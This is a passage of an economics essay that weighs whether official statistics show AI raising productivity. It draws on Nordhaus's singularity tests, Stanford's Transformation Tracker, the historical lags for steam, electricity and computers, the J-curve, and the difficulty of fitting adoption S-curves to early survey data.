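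Economists also misread the revival once they had seen it. By 2000 some of them, including Greenspan, thought new technology had permanently raised productivity growth, according to *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a discussion paper from Australia's central bank. Growth slowed again in the mid-2000s, and it averaged only about 1 percent a year between 2010 and 2019 on the FRED series.

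The episode makes it believable that official statistics could go three or four years without showing an AI-driven acceleration of about a percentage point, which is roughly what the table of statistical power would lead us to expect. The episode is not a precedent for the statistics failing to show a much larger acceleration.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

A transformation of the economy should appear in more than one statistical series. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) is a guide to the public data that could show whether AI's effects are spreading beyond investment to jobs and productivity. The economist William Nordhaus had proposed more formal tests nearly a decade earlier.

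In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) defined a singularity as the point beyond which improvements in computing make economic growth accelerate, and he set the practical threshold at growth of 20 percent a year. In his model, whether the economy can get there depends on how easily information technology can replace the other inputs to production, above all labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is below one, labour remains a bottleneck and cheaper computing eventually stops adding to growth. If it is above one, firms keep replacing workers with machines until machines do nearly all the work.

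At that stage, machines are producing more machines, which are also improving. The growth rate of output then approaches *h* + *sc*e^(*ht*), where *h* is the yearly rate at which information technology improves, *s* is the share of output that people invest, *c* is a constant and *t* is time. The second term keeps increasing, so the growth rate rises without limit. In a simulation where technology improves by 10 percent a year and the elasticity is 1.25, growth explodes only after about 70 years.

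Nordhaus derived six signs that such a process was under way and checked them against American data up to about 2015:

- Labour and capital should be easy to substitute for each other. The evidence was ambiguous, with an elasticity close to one.
- Productivity growth should be rising. It wasn't. TFP growth had peaked in the 1950s.
- Capital's share of national income should be rising. It was, by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000.
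- The amount of capital per unit of output should be rising at an accelerating rate. It had been falling slowly.
- Information technology, including software, should be a growing part of the capital stock. It was.
- Productivity should be rising quickly in industries that merely use information technology. It wasn't, at least not broadly.

Google's chief economist Hal Varian raised a common objection to this kind of evidence when he argued that statisticians were failing to capture a productivity explosion in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus replied that if business technology were improving more than the statistics showed, the companies that bought it would have unexplained productivity growth. That is a good answer for tools sold to businesses, but not for free chatbots that people use at home, whose benefits GDP mostly misses. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tries to measure such benefits in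 its *AI Economic Indicators* dashboards by asking people how much money they would accept to give up generative AI.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and put it a century or more away by extending the two positive trends in a straight line. Capital's share, for example, would reach 80 percent, the level at which his model takes off, in about 2100, give or take twenty years. These dates deserve little weight, because a straight line is a poor way to project a process that should accelerate if the theory is right. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argued that the theory itself had failed because four of its six predictions had the wrong sign. But the model allows for decades of ordinary growth before any acceleration, so the tests were better evidence that acceleration had not started than that it never would.

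### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* describes the Transformation Tracker, in which Brynjolfsson's group updates this approach for transformative AI. The tracker keeps three of Nordhaus's indicators and adds nine. The researchers dropped the ratio of capital to output because they were unsure which way it should move. It would rise if machines accumulate before they raise output, as Nordhaus assumed, but it could fall if each unit of capital produces more and more in a highly automated economy. Nordhaus's negative result for this ratio may therefore not count against a large effect in the making.

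For each indicator, the researchers fit a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allow for the tendency of one unusual period to follow another. They then use a bootstrap, simulating many artificial histories from the fitted model to see what chance alone could produce. Because the original trend is only an estimate, they refit the model to each artificial history before simulating what might have come after 2019. This gives a range of values to expect without a transformation, which they compare with the average of the latest year's actual data. An average at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence, one at or below the 20th as contradictory, and anything else as neutral.

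On July 1, 2026, none of the twelve was contradictory:

| Verdict | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence (2) | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence (4) | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software's share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral (6) | Growth in output, TFP and labour productivity; energy consumption; two measures of capital's contribution along the supply chain |

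The lab itself summarized its results as "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". That is a fair reading, and if anything the count of two strong and four mild results makes the case for transformation look stronger than it is.

The problem is that the researchers define normal as each indicator staying flat at its 2010 level, with a simulated range around that, instead of extending its trend forward from 2019. If an indicator has risen by half a percentage point every year since 1997 and continues to do so, by 2026 it will be 8 points above its 2010 level. Unless it is very noisy, it will count as strong evidence even though its trend hasn't changed. This seems to have happened with both of the tracker's strong indicators. The lab notes that each "continues its historical upward trend". Years before ChatGPT was released, Nordhaus found that capital's share of income was rising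 and that software and other intellectual property were growing as a share of the capital stock.

The researchers deliberately chose a flat baseline so that a continuing trend would count as evidence. This choice has some merit, because if the economy has been moving towards automation since the 1990s, we should expect a rising capital share, and a reversal would have been evidence against that. But finding out whether AI has changed anything since 2022 requires a comparison with the earlier trend, which would probably change the two strong verdicts to neutral.

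The mild verdicts are also weaker evidence than they may seem. The cut-off is the 80th percentile, so about one indicator in five, or two of the remaining ten, should reach at least "mild" by chance. Four did, but several of the twelve overlap, so they aren't independent evidence. Electricity generation and information equipment mainly reflect data-centre construction, not what people gain from AI. Real interest rates may partly reflect expectations of future growth, but many other things affect them.

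Among the neutral indicators, the two supply-chain measures are the most specific to transformative AI. They estimate how much of each dollar spent on a product ultimately pays for machines and other capital, counting every supplier. At 100 percent, machines would be making machines with no human labour. The figure for electronics is flat or falling slightly, and the highest figure for any industry is below its peak from earlier this century. This evidence that no such process has begun is stronger than the evidence from the strong verdicts that it has.

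The neutral verdict on labour productivity is less informative. Annual growth up to 2019 had a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, so productivity would have to grow roughly 1 point faster than its 2010 trend rate to register as mild evidence on the tracker, and roughly 2 points faster to register as strong evidence. An AI boom as large as the computer boom of the 1990s could therefore register as neutral or mild.

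## How long did steam, electricity and computers take to raise productivity?

Official figures could be missing a moderate gain from AI, or the gain may not have arrived yet. For earlier general-purpose technologies, the adoption lag (the time between a technology becoming available and its wide, effective use) lasted decades. Steam took about eighty years to make its largest contribution to productivity, electricity about forty and computers about twenty-five. The causes of the delay differed each time, which matters when applying this history to AI.

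### Steam in Britain

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam added to the growth of British labour productivity between 1760 and 1910. He used growth accounting, which divides growth among its sources. For each kind of machine, this method multiplies the growth in machines per worker by the share of national income that goes to the machines' owners. It assumes that machines earn what they add to output.

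Between 1850 and 1870, stationary steam engine horsepower per worker grew by 5.2 percent a year. Income from these engines was about 1.2 percent of national income, so they added 0.012 × 5.2, or roughly 0.06 percentage points, to annual growth. Better engines also made power cheaper, which added another 0.06 points. Steam railways added 0.26, for a total of 0.38.

| Period | Steam's addition to annual growth in British labour productivity |
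|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 points |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 points |
| 1830–50 | 0.20 points |
| 1850–70 | 0.38 points |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 points |

Steam contributed almost nothing to productivity for sixty years because for most purposes it wasn't yet good enough. In 1830 steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of Britain's capital and supplied no more power than waterwheels did. In a Lancashire textile mill, a horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Then engineers built boilers that could safely hold high-pressure steam, which cut the coal needed for a given amount of power by more than half. The annual cost fell to £13 by 1850 and £8 by 1870. A mill owner who kept a waterwheel in 1820 was usually making a sensible choice, so the delay was mostly the time it took to improve the engine.

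Even at its peak, steam's measured contribution was well below the 1 to 1.5 points that Syverson gave as typical of general-purpose technologies. If annual productivity figures were as noisy as modern American ones, an effect of 0.38 points would take nearly 60 years to reach two standard errors. Crafts left out indirect gains, such as those from the larger factories and industrial towns that better engines made possible, and he thought these gains were probably important after 1850. The true figure is therefore likely to be higher, but he still thought it was a mistake to attribute nineteenth-century British growth mainly to steam.

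### Electricity in American factories

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned a steel shaft running the length of the building. Belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881, and electric motors were driving some factory machines within a few years, but most factories kept their shafts for decades.

Electric motors spread slowly through American manufacturing. They supplied well under half a percent of its mechanical power at the end of the 1880s, about 5 percent in 1899 and 11 percent in 1904, according to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000). The share passed 50 percent around 1919 and reached nearly 80 percent in 1929, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003). Total factor productivity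 in manufacturing also rose slowly at first, growing by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades and then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929.

At first, factory owners used electric motors to drive the shafts, as steam engines had. In this arrangement, called group drive, each motor turned a section of shaft that powered several machines. This saved some energy, but owners kept the shafts, belts and layout, and often the old engine too, so they had paid for extra equipment without changing how people worked.

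The large gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order in which materials passed through the plant, instead of placing them near a shaft. Without heavy shafts hanging from the ceiling, they could put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Workers could also alter one department without stopping the others. Factories therefore produced more with the same machines and buildings. Output per unit of capital rose during the 1920s in fifteen of seventeen major industry groups, and the industries that had electrified most tended to gain most.

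Owners had good reasons to wait. Their old factories still worked, and replacing them was rarely profitable. Electricity from the grid became substantially cheaper only between 1914 and 1917, after utilities had built large power stations and connected them across whole regions. Political changes helped by freeing the utilities from regulation by individual towns and making it easier for them to raise money.

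Changes in the labour market also helped electricity raise productivity. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought more than a million people a year to the United States before 1914. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to other prices, than they had been a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, workers changed jobs less often, and investment was strong. David and Wright attribute the productivity surge of the 1920s to both electrification and these changes, so the length of the forty-year delay did not depend only on electric motors. It might have lasted longer if labour had been cheap and investment weak.

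TFP rose by 76 percent in manufacturing over the decade but by only 22 percent, or about 2 percent a year, in the private economy as a whole. So a forecaster in 1925 would have found far clearer evidence of the gains in factory records than in national totals.

### Computers and Solow's remark

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This puzzle became known as the Solow paradox. David calculated that computers had spread about as far through the American economy by the late 1980s as electricity had through American factories at the start of the century, so it was too early to expect much effect on productivity.

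The way companies used computers also resembled group drive. Many used personal computers as little more than screens and keyboards for their existing mainframes. Others gave staff general-purpose machines without changing how departments worked. By the 1990s, training, support and the time people spent solving problems could bring a business's total cost of owning a personal computer to ten times its purchase price.

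The revival that forecasters were slow to recognise lasted about a decade. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in 2019 that American labour productivity grew by 2.8 percent a year between 1995 and 2004, then by 1.3 percent a year between 2005 and 2016. Growth also slowed in 28 of the 29 other countries in their OECD data. The economist Robert Gordon sees the decade of fast growth as a one-off interruption of a long slowdown. The productivity gains lasted, but computers did not permanently raise the growth rate.

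The growth-accounting figures complicate the story. Crafts drew on work by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel that estimated the contribution of information and communications technology, including the industries that made it:

| Period | Annual growth in US labour productivity | Part due to information and communications technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–90 | 1.36% | 0.68 points |
| 1991–95 | 1.54% | 0.87 points |
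| 1996–2001 | 2.43% | 1.79 points |

If these estimates are right, computers and related equipment already accounted for half of productivity growth when Solow made his remark. Total growth was low because nearly everything else contributed so little. Crafts suggested that the real paradox was that people had expected so much. AI could likewise add more than half a percentage point a year to productivity growth while total growth still looks disappointing.

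These estimates rely on growth accounting, which assumes that computers earn a normal return and so partly assumes that they were worth buying. The method also can't show how fast productivity would have grown without computers, since companies might have bought other equipment instead. Sichel had earlier calculated that computer hardware and software, the only items he covered, contributed about 0.26 percentage points a year between 1987 and 1993.

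### When to start counting

The length of each lag depends on the starting date. Steam's lag is about eighty years from Watt's patent to 1850, when its strongest period began, but *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), the published version of the study, puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt. For computers, the lag to 1995 is over forty years from the commercial mainframes of the early 1950s, about twenty-five from the first microprocessors, and about fourteen from the IBM personal computer of 1981.

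How long AI has had to raise productivity also depends on the starting point. If it is ChatGPT, four years have passed. If it is the rapid improvement in image recognition in the early 2010s, AI is about as old as the IBM personal computer was in 1995. The later date is more reasonable for questions about language models, because earlier systems could do very little of the same work. But anyone who chooses a late start for AI should choose a comparable one for computers, which makes the historical lag much shorter than the forty years people often quote.

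### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a factory or an office takes time and money, and official statistics count most of the cost without counting what it creates. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, worked out how this distorts measured productivity. The standard growth-accounting formula is:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share of income × growth in labour)

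Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units of output a year. For two years, it takes ten of them off their usual jobs to redesign its work around new software. The firm now sells 90 units a year, and the formula shows a 10 percent fall in TFP because output has dropped while labour and capital haven't changed. But the ten workers have also been producing a better way of working. If we value each year's redesign at what they would otherwise have produced, total output is still 100.

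In the third year the ten return to their old jobs. The firm has put 20 units' worth of effort into its new processes. If that investment earns a return of 15 percent, or 3 units a year, the firm sells 103 units and measured TFP is 3 percent higher than at the start. But those 3 units are the return on an asset that the statisticians left out of the firm's capital. Once they include it, TFP is back at 100.

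| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output sold | 100 | 90 | 103 |
| New processes created | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Measured TFP | 100 | 90 | 103 |
| TFP with the new processes counted | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In this example, measured TFP falls and then rises in a J shape, although true TFP never changes. In a real economy, the technology may also raise true TFP. The mismeasurement would then understate the gain at first and overstate the later acceleration.

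Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American TFP at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9 percent higher than the official figure if the statistics had counted such investments connected with computer hardware and software. If the whole gap had opened in the thirty years after Solow's remark, official figures would have understated TFP growth by about half a percentage point a year, which is as large as many estimates of AI's present effect.

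But economists have to infer this investment, because companies don't record it. Much of the evidence comes from the stock market. Companies that used computers heavily were worth far more than their buildings and equipment, and researchers attributed much of the difference to training, software and better organisation. Share prices can also be high because a company has little competition or investors are too hopeful. The method is therefore least reliable during a stock market boom, when economists may mistake investors' enthusiasm about AI for useful reorganisation.

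Even if the theory is right, there is a limit to how much growth a J-curve can hide. For an extra percentage point of growth a year to go unmeasured for four years, companies would now have to be putting about 4 percent of GDP more into uncounted reorganisation than they were at the start. That is like one worker in 25 switching from making things for customers to redesigning the business. It is also about one and a half times what American companies spend on data centres and the equipment inside them, most of which GDP does count as investment. A J-curve could plausibly hide AI adding a few tenths of a point to annual growth, but not AI transforming the economy.

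The curve doesn't have to turn upwards, either. If the redesign in the example had failed, the firm would have lost 20 units of output and gone back to selling 100. David warned that companies may spend heavily on "blind alleys" during such a transition and eventually abandon them.

### Average lags and whether they have shortened

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The lags varied greatly. In an earlier version of the study, they averaged 47 years with a standard deviation of 39, according to Ars Technica's *High tech adoption happening faster driving economic growth*.

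The 45-year figure measures how long technologies took to reach a country, whereas the lags for steam and electricity measure how long a country took to become more productive with them. It is also an average over 166 countries, which makes it a poor guide to the United States, where many of these technologies arrived early. We therefore can't use it to estimate when AI should appear in American productivity data.

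The evidence that lags have shortened is more useful. In the earlier version of Comin and Hobijn's study, technologies invented ten years later reached countries 4.3 years sooner after their invention. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended this kind of analysis to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones. They found an average lag of 41 years, with a fall from 50 years for pre-1950 technologies to 15 years for post-2000 ones.

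Adoption lags have probably shortened, but the estimated fall may be too large. Countries that will adopt a 2005 invention in the 2040s are missing from the data or have lags that are hard to estimate, which pulls down the average for recent inventions. The fall also can't continue at the same rate indefinitely. At 4.3 years per decade, an average lag of 47 years would reach zero for a technology invented about 110 years later.

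### Why a long lag is no promise

Researchers study these technologies because they spread, so the studies can show how long successful technologies took, but not how likely a new one is to succeed. That likelihood depends on how often promising technologies fail.

A technology that never matters also shows no effect in its early years. Suppose that nine in ten technologies with large eventual effects show none after four years, while all the failures show none. Showing no effect is then 0.9 times as likely for a future success as for a failure, so someone who began with even odds of success should lower their probability from 50 to about 47 percent. If only three in ten eventual successes showed no effect for that long, the probability would fall to 23 percent. Longer lags bring the likelihood ratio closer to one, which weakens the evidence against success, but they can't push it above one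 and turn it into evidence for success, because failures always show no effect.

David thought the analogy with electricity justified telling disappointed observers in 1990 that they might be judging computers too soon. He did not think electricity's history showed that a productivity surge was coming, and he warned against using its curve to predict the path of computers. He wrote that close numerical resemblances between the two cases were more likely than not to be coincidences.

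A slow period by itself is also a poor guide to the next one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost no link between labour productivity growth in one decade and the next, and much the same for TFP, with an R² of about 0.03 at most. The computer revival fits this pattern, since it came after two weak decades and was followed by another.

### Reasons for a shorter or similar lag with AI

AI avoids several of the delays that held back steam and electricity. To use electricity, factory owners needed new wiring, new motors and often new buildings, but most office workers already have a device that can run a chatbot, and they can instruct it in ordinary language. Electric motors supplied under half a percent of factory power after nearly a decade, whereas generative AI reached a large minority of American workers within three years of ChatGPT's release. AI has also improved much faster than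 steam engines did, and their slow improvement accounted for most of steam's delay.

However, easy access removes only part of the delay. The machine itself was a small part of what a personal computer cost a business. People still use AI for only a small share of their working hours. Using natural language should reduce the cost of training, but someone still has to decide which tasks to hand over, check the results, and change the jobs that feed into those tasks or depend on them.

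The best reason to doubt that AI will take as long as earlier technologies to raise productivity is that it may be able to help businesses reorganise around it. An electric motor couldn't design a factory to make good use of it, but an AI agent can already write and test the software that connects a call centre's billing records to an automated assistant, and draft new instructions for staff. If such agents become reliable at reorganising a business, each improvement in AI will also shorten the wait for its benefits.

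Better AI models won't remove every obstacle to adoption. A hospital that lets software read scans without a radiologist needs a regulator's permission and must know who will pay if the software misses a tumour. A bank must be able to explain to its supervisors why it refused a loan. These questions involve courts, insurers and legislators, and a better model doesn't necessarily make them decide faster. Factories adopting electricity similarly had to wait for changes in utility regulation as well as for better motors.

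Old office procedures may last longer than old factories. David made this point in a 1990 article that the blogger Buteau summarises. A factory with shafts and belts eventually wears out, which gives its owner an occasion to build something different. A company's approval procedures and databases don't wear out in the same way, so it can keep inefficient ones indefinitely. New companies organised around AI from the start could avoid this problem, but they need time to take customers from the old ones.

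All of this assumes that people remain central to production and have to reorganise around a new tool. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) agrees that general-purpose technologies usually transform economies gradually, but argues that if AI could replace human labour in most fields, its closest parallels would be the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. The lags seen with electricity and computers would be a weak guide to such AI.

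For AI as a tool, the lag will probably be well below electricity's forty years, but a lag of only three or four years would be extraordinary. A reasonable central guess is ten to fifteen years from ChatGPT's release. This is close to the interval between the IBM personal computer and the productivity revival of 1995, and it allows for faster access to the technology but slow reorganisation by firms. Productivity would then rise visibly between 2032 and 2037. On that timetable, the lack of a visible gain in 2026 is roughly what we should expect, but if there were still none in the late 2030s, that would be strong evidence that AI's effect on productivity is not comparable to electricity's.

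## What can the early part of an adoption curve reveal about the rest?

Expecting a lag of ten to fifteen years means assuming that businesses will keep adopting AI until they use it widely. Adoption figures so far are weak evidence of whether they will. Adoption of a new technology typically follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off at a ceiling. Data from the beginning of the curve mostly show how fast adoption is growing, and very little about where it will stop.

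### The logistic curve

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

y(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀)))

Here *y* is the share of people or firms that use the technology at time *t*, and *K* is the ceiling, the share that will eventually use it. The parameter *r* is the speed of adoption, and *t₀* is the midpoint, when adoption reaches half its ceiling.

On a logistic curve, adoption grows at a yearly rate of *r* × (1 − *y*/*K*), where *y* is current adoption, *K* is its ceiling and *r* is the initial growth rate. While *y* is a small fraction of *K*, growth is nearly exponential. As adoption approaches the ceiling, fewer people are left to persuade and the growth rate falls. The ceiling can be estimated only from this slowdown. When adoption is at 5 percent of its ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by just 5 percent, which is hard to notice. At the midpoint it has fallen by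 half.

Suppose that 1 percent of firms use each of two technologies, and that *r* is 0.8 a year for both. One will level off at 10 percent of firms and the other at 80 percent.

| Years later | Ceiling of 10% | Ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 32.7% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 77.9% |

After one year, the adoption rates of the two technologies differ by 0.2 percentage points, which is the typical sampling error of a survey of 5,000 firms. A forecaster who sees adoption at 2 percent can't conclude that the technology will stay marginal. A doubling of adoption in a year doesn't show that the technology will become common either, because adoption of both roughly doubled.

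After two years the gap is more than a percentage point, and a good survey could detect it if the forecaster already knew *r*. But the forecaster has to estimate the speed, the midpoint and the ceiling from the same few readings. Suppose three yearly surveys find 1.0, 2.0 and 3.5 percent. The only logistic curve through those points levels off at 8 percent. If the middle survey had found 1.9 percent, the ceiling would be 27 percent. If it had found 1.8 percent, the growth rate would be rising and no logistic curve would fit. Sampling error alone could easily produce differences of this size.

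### Fitted ceilings in practice

The classic study of adoption curves concerns hybrid corn, which American farmers began planting widely in the 1930s. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to its use in each state and in smaller farming districts. The curves had a similar shape everywhere, but regions differed in when adoption started, how fast it spread and where it levelled off. Griliches dated the start to when hybrid seed covered 10 percent of a region's corn land (Stokey 2018). So a forecaster who knew the whole curve for one state could still have been badly wrong about another that had just reached 10 percent.

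Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid corn and the economics of innovation*, attributed regional differences in adoption to how profitable the new seed was. Estimating the seed's value to farmers who had not yet planted it is a more promising way to predict the ceiling on adoption than extending the curve. Early adoption figures can't reveal that value, because the first farmers to switch were probably those with the most to gain.

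The ceiling on adoption can also move. Knudson (1991), in *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models*, compared two models of how semi-dwarf wheat spread in the United States. The model that let the ceiling shift as the technology changed, and allowed farmers to give up the new varieties, fitted the data better than the one with a fixed ceiling. Similarly, a ceiling estimated from how people use AI now would apply, at best, to the AI systems they have now.

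In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis measured the errors in fitted curves by generating artificial data from known curves, adding errors, and fitting a logistic curve some 35,000 times. Their rule of thumb for the accuracy of a fit applies when the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, but few forecasters interested in a new technology can wait until half of the curve is complete.

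With real products, the errors often follow a pattern. Marketing researchers commonly use the Bass model, a relative of the logistic curve in which some people adopt on their own initiative and others copy existing users. Van Den Bulte and Lilien, in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, examined the tendency of such models to produce an estimated ceiling close to the number of adopters in the last period with data. As researchers add later observations, their estimate of how strongly people copy each other also tends to fall. A forecaster who relies on such a fit may therefore conclude, year after year, that a product has nearly finished spreading.

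Raising every fitted ceiling wouldn't solve the problem. A follow-up study, *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the estimates can drift in opposite directions depending on whether the true curve is lopsided towards early or late adopters. Forecasters don't know which way the curve is lopsided until most people have adopted.

### How fast AI has spread

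By August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, nearly 40 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI. According to the Harvard Gazette (2024), the internet had reached 20 percent after two years, and the personal computer had reached 20 percent after three, the earliest point researchers could measure. These comparisons come from Bick, Blandin and Deming, who count the years from each technology's first mass-market product.

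Measurement affects even this well-known result. The working-paper version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* estimated that in late 2024, 23 percent of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and concluded that adoption at work had been as fast as for the PC. The published version raises the estimate to 27 percent and concludes that adoption at work was faster than for the PC. It also raises the share of all adults who use generative AI from nearly 40 percent to 45 percent. Revisions of four or five points matter little to the claim that AI spread quickly, but they could substantially change the ceiling of an adoption curve fitted to the data.

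AI's lead over the PC is also less impressive than it looks, because PCs were expensive and many AI tools are free. The low price helps explain why so many people have tried AI, but it doesn't show how many will come to depend on it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* points out that widespread adoption is "neither necessary nor sufficient for broader economic impact".

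Survey data now make it unlikely that generative AI use will level off at 65 percent of adults, which no one could have concluded in 2023, but we can still hardly distinguish a ceiling of 80 percent from one of 100 percent. The share of adults who use generative AI was about 45 percent in August 2024, on the revised estimate, and 54.6 percent a year later, according to *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025). By May 2026 it was 62 percent. A logistic curve through the first two readings predicts 61.9 percent for May 2026 if the ceiling is 100 percent, and 61.0 percent if it is 80 percent. Each wave of the survey has about 5,000 respondents, which gives a sampling error of about 0.7 points, nearly as large as the gap between the two predictions. The curves would differ by six points in 2028.

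The evidence on firms is thinner. The Census Bureau put the share of firms using AI at 18 percent at the end of 2025 and at a quarter in its latest results. A logistic curve through those two points could level off anywhere above a quarter. A year from now, the share would be about 28 percent if the ceiling is 30 percent, and about 33 percent if the ceiling is 90 percent. Another year of data will therefore help, if the bureau asks the same question in the same way.

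Survey wording can considerably affect measured AI use. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* that surveys of workers find more AI use in the United States than in Europe, while surveys of firms find the opposite. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab compares three series on American workers. One shows use at work falling, while the other two show it rising towards 50 percent.

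Executives know their own plans, so they could in principle supply the evidence about the ceiling that the early curve doesn't provide. In a survey of seven countries between May and July 2026, they expected only modest growth. A net 4 percent of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some within three years, and in most of the countries firms expected their use of generative AI to decline. This is a reason to take a low ceiling seriously, at least for the number of firms that use AI. But executives are judging the tools they know, and as with wheat, better ones could raise the ceiling.

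### Users, hours and output

According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, nearly 90 percent of people who use generative AI use it every week, but only about a quarter use it every day.

In the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, the share of working hours that involve AI rose much more slowly after mid-2025. A logistic curve through the readings of 4.1, 5.7 and 6.3 percent levels off at about 6.5 percent, while the fitted ceiling for the share of adults who use AI is at least 80 percent.

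The low figure could be right if most workers have already found what current tools can do for them. But it is more probably an example of the bias that Van den Bulte and Lilien described, because another series from the same survey doesn't look close to a ceiling. Bick, Blandin and Deming report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* that the share of working hours saved by AI fell from 1.81 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.75 percent in the third, then rose to 2.16 percent two quarters later. Someone fitting a curve just after the fall might have concluded that the savings had peaked.

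The number of users and the effect on output can follow different curves even with perfect data. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, show why by multiplying use by gain, as The Economist did, but separately for each task, and then adding up the results:

productivity gain = sum over tasks of (task's share of all work × share of workers who use AI for it × gain from using it)

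Suppose a firm's staff spend 10 percent of their time on emails and 10 percent on cost estimates. AI makes them 5 percent more productive at emails and 40 percent more productive at estimates. At first, everybody uses it for emails and nobody uses it for estimates, so the firm gains 0.1 × 1 × 0.05, or 0.5 percent. Then half the staff start using it for estimates too, which adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 2 percent. The firm's total gain is now 2.5 percent, five times what it was, even though the share of staff who use AI has stayed at 100 percent.

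American workplaces resemble the first stage of this example. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI between August 2025 and May 2026. But fewer than 3 percent of individual tasks had a majority of workers using AI for them, and no task had more than 70 percent, according to Equitable Growth's summary of the study, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). Among computer and information research scientists, 87 percent use AI, but for different parts of their jobs. The share of workers using AI in that occupation cannot rise much further, but the amount of work they do with it could still grow substantially.

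There is some evidence that people who learn to use AI for one task then try it on others. In one study, people who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation, out of an average of 4.7 tasks per worker. These people may simply have been keener on AI, so the researchers also looked at workers whose other tasks made them more likely to use it. When this made AI use on a worker's other tasks 10 percentage points higher, use on a given task was 5 to 7 points higher. The test assumes that keen workers don't choose jobs with more tasks suited to AI, which may not be quite true.

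Learning won't deepen use everywhere. Only 17 percent of medical secretaries use AI, although a common measure of what AI could do in each occupation predicts 61 percent. For receptionists the figures are 8 and 54 percent. Bick and colleagues suggest that rules on confidential data, rigid procedures and a lack of technical training keep AI use low in such jobs. An employer can provide training fairly quickly, but a privacy law could limit use for years.

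The last part of the formula, the gain from each use, can grow without any new users. If the share of work done with AI grew by 30 percent a year and the gain from each use grew by 20 percent, the effect on output would grow by 56 percent a year. But the effect could grow more slowly than the number of users if the people who join later have less use for AI or use it badly.

### Misjudging exponential growth

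People tend to underestimate exponential growth, so they may be too quick to assume that something that starts small will stay small. In the best-known experiments, published in 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 and asked them to continue it. The answers fitted a model in which people correctly multiply by a constant factor but take account of less than a fifth of the true exponent.

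In one experiment, students underestimated exponential growth more when they saw more data points. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, showed 128 psychology students a process that grew from 3 to 148, presented as three, five or seven numbers, and asked what value it would reach after the same length of time again. The right answer is about 8,100. The equations they fitted to the responses implied a typical answer of around 780 from students who saw three numbers and 320 from those who saw seven. The researchers had expected this because they thought people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when the same rise is divided among more numbers. If they are right, frequent reports of slightly higher AI use could make its growth seem slower than annual reports would.

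People make this error even about real and urgent subjects. In March 2020, participants in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* underestimated the growth in cases over the previous five days by 46 percent on average. The size of the error also depends on how the growth rate is described. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, participants estimated how far a disease would spread, and the correct answer was nearly a million. The median estimate was 15,000 when they were told that cases were growing by 26 percent a day, and 256,000 when the same rate was described as doubling every three days.

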